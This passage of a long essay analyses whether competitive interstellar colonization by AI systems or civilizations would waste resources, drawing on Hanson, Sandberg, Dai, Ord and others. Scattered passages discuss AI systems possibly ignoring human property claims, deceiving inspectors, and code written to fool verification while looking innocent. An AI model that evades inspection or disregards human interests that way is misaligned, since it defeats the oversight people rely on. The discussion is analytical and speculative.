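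The history of factory farming is less encouraging. The world has become much richer since 1900, and many people care about animals at least a little. Yet Forethought notes that factory farming, which didn't exist then, now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. Bostrom and his colleagues could answer that the world isn't nearly rich enough yet, and that better substitutes for meat may remove the conflict. Still, many people can already afford meat from better farms and choose not to buy it.

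A slightly kind AI might also satisfy its kindness with fewer resources than sparing humanity would take. A page that the Longterm Wiki has copied, apparently from Bostrom's website, says, "Humans are relatively expensive but absolutely cheap." An AI that wanted some happy people to exist might get more of them by simulating them with a small part of Earth's energy. It would spare the people now alive only if it cared about them in particular, and about their living more or less as they chose.

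An AI would sacrifice much more by sparing Earth at the beginning of an expansion. In the simple model of Shulman's race, a civilization that left a year late lost a tenth of what it could have won. If leaving Earth's surface alone delayed an AI's departure by a year, the AI would lose that tenth, which is about 200 million times as large as the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth. An AI might be kind enough to leave a gap in a finished Dyson shell for Earth's sunlight, but not kind enough to delay its departure.

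Property rights might help because they don't require anyone to be kind. AI systems that owned factories and star systems would want a rule against taking other people's things, and the simplest rule would protect human owners too. It would protect them less well against sales, since an owner who needed money could sell their last field. It might not cover sunlight, because a collector close to the Sun could intercept it without touching anyone's land.

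AI systems could also follow such a rule among themselves and leave humans out. European settlers in North America enforced one another's property claims in court while taking land from Native people. They needed other settlers to respect their titles, but many found they could ignore Native claims. A rule that also protected the weak would need somebody willing and strong enough to enforce it.

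## The view that coordination could halt the race

An enforcer strong enough to protect the weak could also stop the strong from racing one another, and most of the racers would have reason to welcome it. In Dai's contest, two players who both want to use the galaxies end up with 0.75 each if they race and 1 each if they don't. Both would do better under any division that gives each more than 0.75, even an unequal one such as 1.2 and 0.8.

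AI systems can gain from coordination even if they are neither generous nor easily satisfied. Two paperclip makers that each want every atom they can get would still make more paperclips if neither used up half a galaxy's resources in the race. But each would do better still if only the other kept the agreement, so someone has to make sure that cheating leaves the cheater worse off.

### Dividing space before anyone leaves

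Hanson's colonists race because an empty star system goes to whoever lands first. If every system already had an owner, and everyone else backed the owner's claim, a rival would gain nothing by arriving early, so it would have no reason to use extra resources to travel faster.

Forethought's 2025 essay on compromise gives an example of such a division. Most people in it have ordinary moral views and would be almost fully satisfied with the Milky Way. A smaller group of total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, takes all the other galaxies within reach, so both groups get nearly everything they hoped for. Owners could also swap, because some would care more about nearby stars or rocky planets, and some would worry less that aliens had already settled a distant galaxy. According to the essay, superintelligent AI would probably make negotiation easy and contracts "iron-clad".

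Swapping helps much less when both sides want as much as possible of the same thing. Forethought compares them to worshippers of two different gods. The two groups can't share a temple, though either could make a deal with someone who mainly wants to protect forests. Dividing the timber in advance would still help the worshippers, since both groups would rather build temples with it than burn it.

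Competing actors would first have to agree on their shares. Drawing on political scientist James Fearon's work on war, Assadi explains that two states could avoid fighting if they agreed on each side's chance of victory and divided what they want accordingly. States often fail to do this because proving their strength can weaken them. For example, the United States might find it hard to show that its nuclear missiles would survive a surprise attack without revealing how to destroy them. Likewise, an actor with an unusually fast probe might deserve a larger share, but if it showed its rivals the probe to prove this, they could copy the design.

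A fair division can also be unstable. If a country with a 60% chance of winning a war receives 60% of the disputed resources, it becomes stronger and may later try to take the rest. In space, whoever received the nearest stars could use them to build a fleet and seize the distant ones promised to others.

Assadi discusses several possible remedies. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else, might allow rivals to compare strength safely. Each side could deposit money that it would lose by cheating. Rivals might also jointly build "treaty bots", robots that would enforce the agreement on both of them. Deposits seem the least promising remedy, because an actor that could gain a galaxy by cheating would have to put up something of similar value, and nobody owns anything worth that much before the expansion begins.

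### Who could enforce it

A singleton could enforce the division because nobody could challenge it. Bostrom lists the colonization race among the problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve, and cites Hanson's model. He also suggests that a singleton could change which traits lead to success, to avoid outcomes like the ones he described in 2004, in which competition eliminates consciousness or play. A tax might be enough to do this, without a ban. In the earlier example, thrifty firms grew by 18% a year while others grew by 10%, and an annual tax of about 7% of the thrifty firms' capital would remove their lead. A singleton could collect this tax because the firms would have nowhere else to go.

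Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. People have organized themselves into larger and larger units, from bands to nation states and international bodies, and better surveillance or a decisive lead in AI could continue this trend. Assadi sees the same trend but points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even a world government that lasted a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time Earth remains habitable.

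It might also take a war to create one. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and that a similar acceleration might take some country from 15% to 95%. Even that might not be enough, because nuclear weapons could give the remaining 5% a lot of leverage.

A singleton could rest on a shared moral code instead of a ruler. Bostrom imagines a code that requires its followers to treat one another better than they treat everyone else. Suppose each actor earns 80% of its income alone and 20% from trade spread evenly among the others, and can add 5% by breaking the code. If followers trade only with followers and rule-breakers only with rule-breakers, followers earn more once about five eighths of all actors obey. Everyone else then has a selfish reason to join. But a probe ten light-years away that mines its own materials doesn't need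 to trade, so the threat of losing trade gives it no reason to obey.

Coordination would need no enforcement if all advanced cultures came to want the same future, a case Bostrom also counts as a singleton. Forethought doubts that this will happen. People who can redesign their own minds could move far from their present values, and the further they move, the more their values may diverge. Similarly, two people who set out from the same spot will still be close together after each walks ten metres, but may be far apart after 100 miles.

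Alternatively, a coalition of the strongest actors could control launches and leave everything else alone. Members would license their own probes, watch for unlicensed ones and chase any that got away. Assadi suggests that promoting this kind of coordination may be better than promoting a world government. However, each member would prefer the others to provide the patrols.

### The timing argument

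A coalition has to be able to catch cheats, and Hanson argues that it can't do this indefinitely. In his account, the crucial era starts when competitive colonization between the stars first becomes possible. While the economy near Earth is still growing and inventing quickly, anyone who slips away early is at a disadvantage, because those left behind soon have better ships and many more of them, and can set out years later and still arrive first.

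The table gives the defector a ten-year start. The speeds are fractions of the speed of light.

| Defector's speed | Pursuers' speed | Years from the defector's departure to capture | Light-years from home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 22.5 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 110 | 99 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 1,110 | 1,100 |

In the first row, the pursuers catch the defector long before it reaches the nearest star. In the third, the defector passes through a region with thousands of stars where it could stop and multiply. Even light sent after the defector in the last row would need almost a thousand years to catch up. Once both sides have the same technology, neither gains on the other. Defectors that stopped to build colonies would travel more slowly on average, but so would pursuers that had to stop and rebuild.

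The pursuers' advantage in numbers disappears too. A home economy that doubles every year is about a thousand times richer after ten years, but one that doubles every century is only 7% richer.

Weapons don't solve the problem, because distant targets can dodge. An attacker ten light-years away sees where a ship was ten years ago and needs at least another ten years to hit it. If the ship started drifting sideways at one kilometre per second just after the light the attacker sees left it, it would by then be over 600 million kilometres from its expected position, about four times the distance from Earth to the Sun.

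A colony can't dodge so easily, but in Hanson's model the defence advantage protects people who broke the rules to reach an oasis as well as those who didn't. A coalition that cared more about deterrence than profit might still destroy the oasis from a distance, but that would destroy the resources it had set out to save.

Pursuit might work only for a short time. Hanson speculates that the economy could begin doubling every two weeks this century. If energy use kept pace, the 44 doublings between present use and the Sun's total output would take less than two years, which is less time than many treaties take to negotiate. Growth would probably slow well before then, but that would only weaken the pursuers' advantage sooner.

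Coordination also faces a timing problem, because Hanson's colonists don't leave in large numbers until growth at home slows, which is also when threats from home start to lose their force. A long period without defectors might therefore show only that nobody wanted to leave yet. Hanson writes that once enough varied colonists are far enough away and moving fast enough, competition could no longer be contained.

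He does describe an exception. A strong central government might last for a million years and ensure that all colonists had nearly the same personality. Each colonist would also have to keep its neighbours, descendants and future selves from changing. Colonization would then be slow if all the colonists wanted it to be.

### Sending the rules along with the probes

This exception sounds far-fetched for humans, but it might be easier for AI systems to achieve. Assadi points out that an AI doesn't age or die, can protect its values with error-correcting codes, and could restore an earlier version of itself if they changed. The people who launched the first probes could therefore put the rules on board. Each probe would refuse to land outside its owner's territory or to build a new probe that lacked the same rules, and would help stop any neighbour that broke them. This arrangement resembles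 the nightwatchman state alluded to in the title of Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, which does little except protect people from force, theft and fraud.

Threats from home would then matter much less, because the enforcers would travel with the colonists. The effect of an occasional failure would depend on where it occurred. If one copy in a trillion lost its instructions, and probes settled 10¹⁸ stars, about a million of them would become lawless. Most would be surrounded by obedient neighbours that already held the nearby stars. But a lawless probe at the leading edge would have empty space in front of it, and its descendants could spread there unless its neighbours stopped it quickly.

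Designers could reduce this risk by having probes travel in groups, so that several would have to fail together. They would also have to let all obedient probes travel at close to top speed, since slow ones could never catch a fast one that had gone wrong. A rule only to expand slowly would therefore be much more fragile than a rule to expand quickly, stay within assigned territory and burn no more than necessary.

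### How small a defector could be

The instructions work only if every probe carries them, so the agreement must include or restrain everyone who can build one. Hanson thinks one or two colonists determined to win at any cost could be enough to produce the behaviour he predicts at the frontier, given enough generations of competition. If ten actors can launch probes and each independently has a 99.9% chance of keeping the agreement, the chance that at least one breaks it is about 1%. With a thousand actors, it is about 63%. A coalition would therefore have a much easier task if it acted while few actors could launch probes.

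A defector might not need much energy either. Accelerating a one-gram seed to half the speed of light takes at least 3.9 million kilowatt-hours, about what 390 households use in a year, not counting the energy it needs to slow down. The launcher would be harder to hide than the seed, because delivering that energy within an hour requires nearly four gigawatts, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors. Inspectors could therefore watch for powerful launchers instead of searching for seeds. Launchers would be harder to detect once industry in space used trillions of gigawatts for other things.

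Inspectors would also need to know what the licensed probes would do once the probes had left. Assadi gives a discouraging example from a 2015 programming contest. Contestants had to write software for a device that checks whether an object is a real nuclear warhead. The code had to approve fakes while looking innocent to expert judges. The winning program altered how much of the measurement data the device analysed, so an object containing very little fissile material could pass. A country could use such a program to get credit for dismantling warheads it still had.

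Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid such problems by showing one another their code and rewriting themselves so they can't break a promise. Assadi isn't convinced, because today's AI systems consist mostly of learned numbers that nobody can read like an ordinary program. AI systems might redesign themselves to be easier to inspect, but they might also become better at deception. If inspection remained unreliable, rivals would do better to build the probes together from simple, well-understood parts than to inspect finished ones.

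### Bargaining with someone who doesn't mind waste

Even an agreement that everyone keeps could be very unfair. Suppose that in Dai's contest, B convinces A that B will spend its whole half galaxy whatever happens. The best A can then do is 0.59 galaxies, so A should accept any offer above that, and B can demand almost 1.41 of the two galaxies.

If B carried out the threat, it would end up with 0.71, slightly less than it would get from an ordinary race. A might therefore refuse to give in if B wanted only territory. The threat is much easier to believe if B enjoys the race or doesn't care how much is burned. As in Dai's game with the button, such an actor can benefit without burning anything, because cautious or altruistic actors can't credibly make the same threat. Greenblatt expects negotiation to be fairly easy, since he thinks few actors will have values like a pure expander's. Dai replies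 that the result can be uneven even if negotiation is easy.

Forethought has a similar worry about extortion. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over his resources. Bob may lose most of what he owns even if she never harms an animal. People with good values might also be less willing to make threats. Forethought isn't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented extortion, because those who expected to profit from threats would have a reason to oppose it.

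An early division would limit what anyone could threaten, because an actor can't threaten to burn half a galaxy before it controls one. But during the negotiations, an actor able to start the race early could threaten to do so.

A pure expander that valued speed or spending for its own sake would accept no division, so the other actors would have to keep it from arising or stop it from growing. They would need to act early, because even an actor that starts with 1% of all resources can overtake the rest within decades if it grows much faster.

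Carlsmith accepts that some such restraint is probably necessary for the best futures, but he also finds it frightening. It might mean forbidding people to create certain kinds of minds, or limiting reproduction, technology, military power and travel into space. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

Inspectors would also struggle to identify the right targets, because they couldn't tell a pure expander from a patient one that was still expanding by behaviour alone. A speed limit for everyone would avoid judging motives, but it would restrict many harmless actors to catch a few dangerous ones.

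### Aliens who never signed

A civilization that halted its own race might later meet another that hadn't. When a listener raised this, Carlsmith agreed that the restrained civilization would lose to fully grown pure expanders or get caught in an arms race with them. He isn't very worried, because he thinks the simplest explanation for an empty-looking sky is that life is extremely rare. Assadi acknowledges that the coordination problem would arise again whenever two civilizations met, but sets it aside to keep the paper manageable.

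Distance would offer some protection from faster rivals. Suppose an alien civilization starts a billion light-years away at the same time as ours and spreads twice as fast. If we ignore the expansion of space, we would still reach everything first within a sphere about 670 million light-years in radius, which contains hundreds of thousands of large galaxies. Whether we kept them would depend on how easy they were to defend. A coordinated civilization could also expand at nearly top speed and still save the resources its members would have used to get ahead of one another.

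### The price of control

The greatest danger of a singleton is that it might be bad. When one country adopts a ruinous system today, other countries can overtake it, take in its emigrants or give its citizens a model for reform. Bostrom points out that none of these remedies would work against a bad singleton. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, adds that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without a rival pulling ahead. Stagnation might even suit its rulers, who would find it easier to forbid all change than to work out which changes threatened them.

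A well-meaning government could also decay. According to Assadi, Hanson has argued that legal systems, software and firms tend to "rot" as they age, much as living things do, and that a world government without competitors might get steadily worse at governing. An AI government might avoid this by restoring an earlier version of itself. But if it did so whenever anything changed, it would stop exploring and learning, which is the stagnation that Carlsmith fears. He also warns that people who call for more control usually have their favourite version in mind and may get a different one.

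Bostrom replies that a singleton doesn't have to resemble a large human bureaucracy. It could be a machine that enforced a few basic rules and that people hardly noticed in everyday life. It could keep many different societies going, so that they could learn from one another's mistakes. This variety would protect against foolish policies, but a singleton able to preserve it could also end it.

Assadi's third way of escaping competitive pressure, a strong defence advantage, would require less control. Foragers on the Andaman Islands once had no competition from farmers because the farmers had no ships that could reach them. If star systems became equally secure, their owners could live as they liked. Coordination would be necessary only until the available systems had owners able to defend them. Even so, colonists travelling at half the speed of light would need about 150,000 years to reach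 the far side of the Milky Way, and an agreement covering the whole galaxy would have to last that long.

Assadi also doubts that deliberate effort can achieve much. If competition has shaped history more than leaders' decisions have, a decision to end competition may not achieve much either. This concern applies less to decisions that a few actors could make before anyone else could launch.

Whether a singleton is worth the risk depends partly on how much value an uncontrolled race would destroy. Suppose a good singleton would secure the full value of the future and a bad one would leave nothing. If a race would destroy half of that value, a singleton is the better gamble only if its chance of being good is above 50%. If a race would destroy 5%, that chance would have to be above 95%.

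## How much of the contested resources a race would burn

Hanson never estimated how much an uncontrolled race would destroy. Racers can burn extra resources in two main ways, by making each probe faster or by sending more probes. Physics puts a fairly tight limit on how much they can burn for speed, but it is much less clear what limits the number of probes.

### What speed costs

Anders Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, asked how fast a civilization could spread if it had the best technology that physics allows. It starts with a mass R, makes a fraction f of it into probes, and turns the rest into energy to launch them. The energy available is (1 − f)Rc², where c is the speed of light. Accelerating the probes takes (γ − 1)fRc², where γ (gamma) is a number that equals 1 for something at rest and grows without limit as it approaches the speed of light. The two amounts are equal when γ =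 1/f, which gives a speed of

v = c√(1 − f²)

The table shows how long after a light signal the probes would arrive, ignoring the expansion of space.

| Share of mass made into probes | Speed as a fraction of light speed | Years behind light after a billion light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.44 | 1.3 billion |
| 50% | 0.87 | 155 million |
| 10% | 0.995 | 5 million |
| 1% | 0.99995 | 50,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.9999995 | 500 |

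A civilization that cuts the share from 50% to 10% launches a fifth as many probes and gains about 15% in speed. If it then cuts the share from 10% to 1%, it launches a tenth as many probes as it would at 10% and gains another half a percent in speed.

A racer may still accept that trade, poor as it looks, because over a billion light-years the last half a percent of speed gets it there about 5 million years sooner. Diminishing returns in speed therefore don't end a race by themselves. Something has to stop racers from using more resources to go faster, or the extra speed has to take few resources compared with what they are racing for.

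### Braking, dust and radiation

A probe that brakes with a rocket has to carry the fuel all the way. Sandberg calculates that even with a perfect engine, which would turn all its fuel into light, a probe travelling at 0.87c must weigh at least 3.7 times as much as its payload. At 0.995c it must weigh 19.9 times as much. When braking fuel is counted, going 15% faster cuts the number of payloads a civilization can send to about one twenty-seventh, rather than a fifth.

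Ordinary engines are far worse. By the same formula, a probe with a fusion rocket would have to be about 64,000 times as heavy as its payload to stop from 0.87c. It might avoid this by braking with a magnetic sail, and on the longest journeys the expansion of space would slow it down.

Dust also limits how fast a probe can fly. Sandberg assumes that a probe can't survive a collision that releases more energy than the bonds holding it together, which for diamond is about 66 million joules per kilogram. A one-kilogram diamond probe could then survive hitting a 2.5-microgram grain at up to about 0.63c, and a ten-kilogram probe at up to 0.97c. Heavier probes can fly faster, but nobody knows how heavy they need to be, because astronomers disagree about how many large grains there are. Sandberg estimates that the largest grain a probe meets while crossing the whole plane of the Milky Way could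 be anywhere from 7,000 to 20 million times as wide as the typical grain it meets over the distance from Earth to the Sun.

Gas between the stars acts like a beam of radiation on anything moving fast enough. At 0.87c it delivers about 46 kilowatts per square metre, more than 30 times the strength of sunlight at Earth. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997c. A rod one metre long with a cross-section of one square centimetre could travel at up to 0.99995c before getting that hot, because less of its surface faces forward.

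These limits cap the useful speed of a probe. Racers could raise the cap by building heavier and better shielded probes, but even a very high cap would let them use only a tiny share of the contested resources. A solar system has enough resources for a launch at γ = 2, which is 0.87c. Sandberg considers an extreme γ of 100 million, at which collisions with the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang would start creating particles. Launching the same number of probes at that speed would take about 100 million times the energy, so the civilization would have to harvest a region 464 times as wide. Even using up 100 million solar systems would consume only one ten-billionth of the 10¹⁸ stars in the lower estimate that Bostrom and his colleagues cite.

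A modest program could use even fewer resources. In Sandberg's illustration, perfect engines use a mass equal to the Moon's to send around 3 × 10²³ payloads of 30 grams each at 0.87c and stop them at the other end. That is about 30 for each of the 10²² stars he counts in the reachable universe, a higher star count than the one above. To survive the 2.5-microgram grain, each probe would have to weigh about 3.4 kilograms, and the Moon's mass would still be enough to send one to every star.

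All these figures assume that a civilization can turn matter into energy without loss, which nobody knows how to do. Less efficient engines would use more matter, possibly much more, but would also make the highest speeds impossible. Sandberg concludes that the energy used for speed is very small compared with the space within reach.

### Waiting, and being outspent

A racer doesn't always gain by leaving at once. If it can travel at v₁ today, or at a higher speed v₂ after a delay of d years, it should wait whenever

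L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

where L is the distance. A ten light-year trip takes 20 years at half the speed of light and 16.7 years at 0.6, so the faster ship is worth waiting for if it will be ready within 3.3 years. Over a billion light-years, near the speed of light, an improvement of one part in a billion justifies a year's wait. Shulman's latecomer lost ground because it travelled no faster than its neighbour. A year spent improving the engines might win the ground back.

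Sandberg thinks that rival groups from the same civilization might therefore all wait until their technology stops improving. The richest group would then win, because it could send probes of the same mass to every destination its rival has chosen and use its extra resources to make them faster. The poorer group could concentrate on a few targets and send faster probes there, but a richer rival that anticipated this would do the same. The poorer group's best chance is to launch early and in secret.

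Starting with the most resources isn't quite enough to win, though. In one of Sandberg's examples, the first group uses 80% of a solar system's resources to reach a destination 200 light-years away at 0.83c, arriving after 240 years. The second group can manage only 0.55c and would need 361 years. If it gathers resources from nearby stars first, it can travel much faster and arrive after 214 years. It wins only if it spends at least 7 years and no more than 40 gathering. Sandberg calls the first group's plan a major strategic mistake, since that group could have claimed the nearby stars itself.

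This result is bad for a patient expander that starts with few resources and good for one that starts with many. It also suggests racers would compete hardest for resources near their starting points, where they can turn a small early lead into speed.

Once probes reach the maximum possible speed, the richer side no longer wins automatically, because its probes fly no faster than anyone else's. Sandberg calls each launch a lottery ticket, a bet that this probe will arrive safely while the competitor's breaks down. He accepts that racers could use up any amount of resources on such launches. He finds no support for the idea that large-scale settlement must waste a lot, but he makes an exception for the kind of competition Hanson described.

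He also warns that if computation requires far fewer resources as the universe cools, using resources too early could reduce the computation they yield by a factor of 10³⁰. A race that burned very little could therefore still do enormous damage if it made owners afraid to save their resources for later.

### Greenblatt, Ord and Dai

Sandberg's lottery tickets are close to the issue in the discussion of Dai's post *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*. Christiano identified the strategy-stealing assumption in an argument by Jessica Taylor about constant-sum games. It therefore matters whether racers would burn a large part of the prize, because the game would then no longer be constant-sum.

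Greenblatt expected a race to burn only a small share of the contested resources, even with no negotiation. As he understood it, an actor can send a huge number of probes at close to top speed for a very small fraction of its resources, so burning more wouldn't help. He said he hadn't looked into it seriously and might be completely wrong.

The philosopher Toby Ord used to think Hanson was probably right that uncoordinated settlement would squander most of the galaxy's resources, but he now puts the chance at about 30%. One of his reasons is that Hanson's papers are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth of those resources, since colonists might use up nearly all the starlight emitted during the race but leave the stars themselves almost untouched.

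Some arithmetic supports Ord. A race across the Milky Way near the speed of light would last roughly 100,000 years. In that time, a star like the Sun gives off about one hundred-thousandth of the light it will produce in its 10-billion-year life. That is less than one part in 100 million of the total energy in the star's mass. Ord also cites the growing amount of energy needed for each gain in speed, the shielding that fast probes need, and the difficulty of consuming a star quickly.

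Another participant pointed out that most matter in the reachable universe lies between the starting point and the far edge. By the time colonists have stopped in that middle region and begun to harvest it, the frontier may be too far ahead for those resources to affect the race.

Dai agreed that there is little to gain from going faster than 0.99c, but he thought racers would use resources in other ways. They could send more colony ships, and warships to escort them. They might also be able to consume a star much faster than it burns by feeding its matter to small black holes, which physicists expect to turn mass into radiation. If so, the rate at which stars shine would no longer limit how much energy they could use. And if probes couldn't usefully fly farther than about ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies, colonies in the middle would always have new targets within range.

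Dai also pointed out that war could destroy resources directly, and argued that some resources may be worth more per unit in large amounts. For instance, a black hole's capacity to absorb waste heat grows with the square of its mass. If value grew in the same way, two owners with half the matter each would together get only half the value that a single owner would, even if no resources were burned. They could recover the difference by pooling their black holes, if they trusted each other and could spare the resources to transport them.

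Dai has a good answer to the claim that speed is the only thing worth putting resources into, but he hasn't shown that extra ships would win enough territory to justify the resources they use. Ord granted that a contest fought with ever more spacecraft might be very wasteful, but said that nobody has a strong argument either way. He seems right about their exchange, since nobody in it offered a physical estimate of how much territory one more ship would win.

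### How many stops the race makes

Geometry limits how much a race could burn. Suppose colonists fill a sphere in k hops of equal length, and every launch uses resources from places they have already reached. They reach the outermost layer only on the last hop, so nothing there can help launch it. The resources that could serve as launch fuel therefore fill ((k − 1)/k)³ of the sphere.

| Hops from the centre to the edge | Most that launches could burn |
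|---|---|
| 1 | Almost nothing |
| 2 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 73% |
| 150 | 98% |

If a civilization can reach nearly everything in one or two hops, as Ord thinks is possible within a galaxy, launches can't burn most of the resources, however reckless the competitors are. Dai's assumption about range implies many more hops, which puts it at the other end of the table. If neighbouring large galaxies are around 10 million light-years apart, his longest useful hop is about 100 million light-years, and covering the 15 billion light-years within reach would take about 150 hops.

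These are upper limits on launch fuel, and the real figures could be far lower. Sandberg finds that a probe launched at half the speed of light would get 86% farther if it stopped to accelerate again every billion years. But each stop needs to launch only enough probes for one to survive, which uses few resources, so many stops make a large burn possible but not necessary. The limits also leave out fighting at the destination, which could use up the last layer too.

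*Relativistic Colonization*, a post by the pseudonymous writer itaibn, describes a much bleaker outcome, in which the probes never stop. They carry whole societies that do research on the way, perhaps raising their speed from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light, and they collect matter as they go. Itaibn fears that they would burn much, perhaps most, of everything within reach as rocket fuel.

This is physically difficult because matter in a probe's path isn't moving with it, and bringing one kilogram up to 0.99c takes the energy in about six more kilograms of matter. Reaching 0.999c takes three and a half times as much energy as reaching 0.99c, for 0.9% more speed. One reader objected that a probe flying straight at the lower speed would beat one that swerved from star to star at the higher speed. The writer replied that probes on similar routes would still compete with one another. The scenario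 seems possible, but it depends on scooping up and using matter at nearly the speed of light, and nobody has worked out how to do that.

### A contest with any number of players

Dai's contest, in which doubling your spending doubles your odds, needs one more number before it can represent both sides of this dispute. Economists use a more general rule, in which A's share of the prize is

cA^r / (cA^r + cB^r)

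Here cA and cB are what the players spend, and r measures how strongly spending affects the result. When r is 1, this is Dai's contest. When r is 0.1, doubling your spending improves your odds by only 7%.

Suppose n equal players compete for a prize worth V and each spends c. One player's winnings then rise at a rate of rV(n − 1)/(n²c) for each extra unit it spends. It stops when that rate falls to 1, so each spends rV(n − 1)/n². Together they burn this fraction of the prize:

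r(n − 1)/n

The table's last column covers a different case, in which a pure expander spends everything against one patient rival that chooses its best reply. As in Dai's example, each starts with half a galaxy and the prize is one galaxy.

| r | Burned by two patient players | Burned by ten | Pure expander's final share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 9% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 45% | 49% |
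| 1 | 50% | 90% | 55% |

The value of r therefore affects both how much a race wastes and who wins it. If r is 0.1, the pure expander's share of all resources falls from half to 39%, because it burns half a galaxy to win only slightly more than half of the next one. If r is 1, its share grows. The break-even value is between 0.5 and 0.6. Greenblatt expects little waste, which fits a low r, and in that case selection would work against pure expanders in a contest of this kind.

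More players increase the waste, but the effect levels off. If r stays the same, going from two independent AI systems to ten nearly doubles the waste, while going from ten to a million adds only about another ninth.

The formula works only until the players burn the whole prize, which two players do when r reaches 2. When r is higher still, a player with even a slight advantage tends to win everything, and the players have to act unpredictably. *Timing Games*, published on a forum run by the research group Flashbots, analyses a similar race among automated traders. Each pays a fee for every attempt to be first after an uncertain moment. In equilibrium, their expected profit is zero however many traders compete, so even two of them spend, on average, everything they win.

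Real racers also can't spend what they don't yet own. If they hold one star system and are competing for a thousand, they might burn the whole system, but that would be only about 0.1% of the total. A contest becomes very wasteful when the prize is about as large as what the players already have. This happens at Hanson's flat frontier, where each region opens up another of the same size, but not in a short race with long hops.

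Unequal wealth also has a different effect here than in Sandberg's race. If A starts with nine tenths of galaxy 1 and B with one tenth, and r is 1, B spends all it has and A spends about 0.22 of the galaxy. B wins 32% of galaxy 2, and its share of the remaining resources rises from 10% to 19%. Economists call this the paradox of power, as in the title of the textbook chapter *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, which treats war as one possible outcome of such contests. The poorer side gains because it has more reason to fight for each extra unit. Sandberg assumes that the faster probe takes the whole system and that both sides know who will win, so in his race the poorer side gets nothing.

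### What would settle the number

The value of r depends on how much luck, rather than spending, decides who wins. If a racer roughly doubles the energy it puts into each probe, raising γ from 10 to 20, the probe arrives about 41 days earlier on a journey of 30 light-years. A breakdown or a slow landing could easily delay it by more than that, so spending would have little effect on who won. Over the 2.5 million light-years to the Andromeda galaxy, the gain is about 9,500 years. Unless delays on such journeys were also very long, the extra energy would nearly always decide the race, and r would be high.

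This applies only below the speed ceiling. At the ceiling, extra energy saves no time, and r for speed falls to zero. We would therefore learn more about the waste by measuring the dust between galaxies than by doing thought experiments about what colonists want.

The effect of sending more probes depends on whether chance affects each one independently. If each has a 50% chance of surviving and all the survivors arrive together, ten probes give a 99.9% chance that at least one gets there, and another ten add almost nothing. But if each probe suffers its own random delay and the first to land takes everything, doubling the number of probes about doubles the odds that one of them wins. That is a true lottery, with r close to 1. If one dust cloud could delay the whole fleet, the race would be less like a lottery and extra probes would help less.

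Fighting could push r higher again. If two fleets reached an empty system at nearly the same time, the larger might destroy the smaller and lose few of its own ships, so a modest lead in numbers would win most of the prize. A strong defence advantage would prevent this if one side had time to settle in before the other arrived. Sandberg assumes that a claimed system is safe, since its owner could burn the resources before giving them up. So his low estimate of waste leaves out the kind of spending that worries Dai most.

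On present evidence, Sandberg's calculations make it unlikely that racers would burn most of the reachable universe for speed alone. They give much less reassurance about ships and war, where r could be near or above 1. Ord's 30% seems reasonable for the chance of an enormous loss, though nobody could show that it is a better estimate than 10% or 50%.

A race could burn this entire solar system and still leave more than 99.9999% of the reachable stars, so the fraction of the universe burned is a poor measure of what a race would do to people on Earth. Dai's contest also favours spending everything at that early stage. Earth has about 0.2% of the mass of the Sun's planets. A racer that left Earth alone and spent 0.2% less would reduce its odds of winning by 0.2% if r were 1, but could lose everything if the richer side always won.

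## Whether a drive to expand is inherited long enough to be selected

An AI system that spares Earth as it expands gives up a fraction of a percent. Small sacrifices like this can eventually let faster-expanding competitors overtake a lineage, but only if its descendants keep making them for enough generations.

Hanson writes in his 2008 chapter that his evolutionary method needs personalities that are stable enough from one generation to the next, enough generations of colonization, and enough variety among the personalities. By "personality" he means a colonist's strategies, goals and plans. He doesn't say how much is enough, but some arithmetic gives a rough idea. The table follows a line that starts with 1% of all colonies and lands more seeds in each generation than everyone else.

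| Seeds landed per generation, compared with rivals | Share after 2 generations | Generations until it holds half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% more | 1.02% | 462 |
| 10% more | 1.2% | 48 |
| Twice as many | 3.9% | 7 |
| Ten times as many | 50% | 2 |

A slight advantage needs hundreds of generations to matter, while a huge one needs only a couple.

What the colonists inherit also matters. Hanson considers colonists that inherit fixed habits, such as launching a set time after landing, whatever the surroundings. Selection could then bring the average habit close to the best one, but colonists would adapt poorly to a crowded region or an unusual star. They might instead inherit a determination to win the race and work out the best behaviour for each place.

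Shulman's patient colonists would work it out too, so selection at the front would favour neither them nor pure expanders, however many generations passed.

### Copying without errors

Shulman expects a colony's instructions to survive because computers can store several copies and compare them. Suppose that damage during a flight flips one bit in a million in each copy, independently of the other copies. If a probe carries three copies and uses the majority value for each bit, a bit is wrong only if it has flipped in at least two copies, which happens about three times in a trillion. An instruction file of one gigabyte has 8 billion bits, so about 2.4% of probes would still have an error, compared with fewer than one in a trillion if each carried seven copies.

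Stored in DNA, all seven copies would weigh less than a billionth of a gram. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives the storage capacity of DNA as about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram.

Copying this accurate provides the stability that Hanson's argument needs, but it stops new variety from appearing. Selection can still act on the variety present at the start. If 100 equal groups launch probes that copy themselves without error, and one group's line lands 10% more seeds per generation than each of the others, that line holds half of all colonies after 48 generations and 99% after 96.

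If copying is perfect, no line can expand faster than the fastest founder. If that founder spends a tenth of its resources on music, its descendants will still do so after they have outcompeted every other line. Bacteria copy themselves imperfectly, so a mutant that put a similar reserve into growth would probably appear sooner or later.

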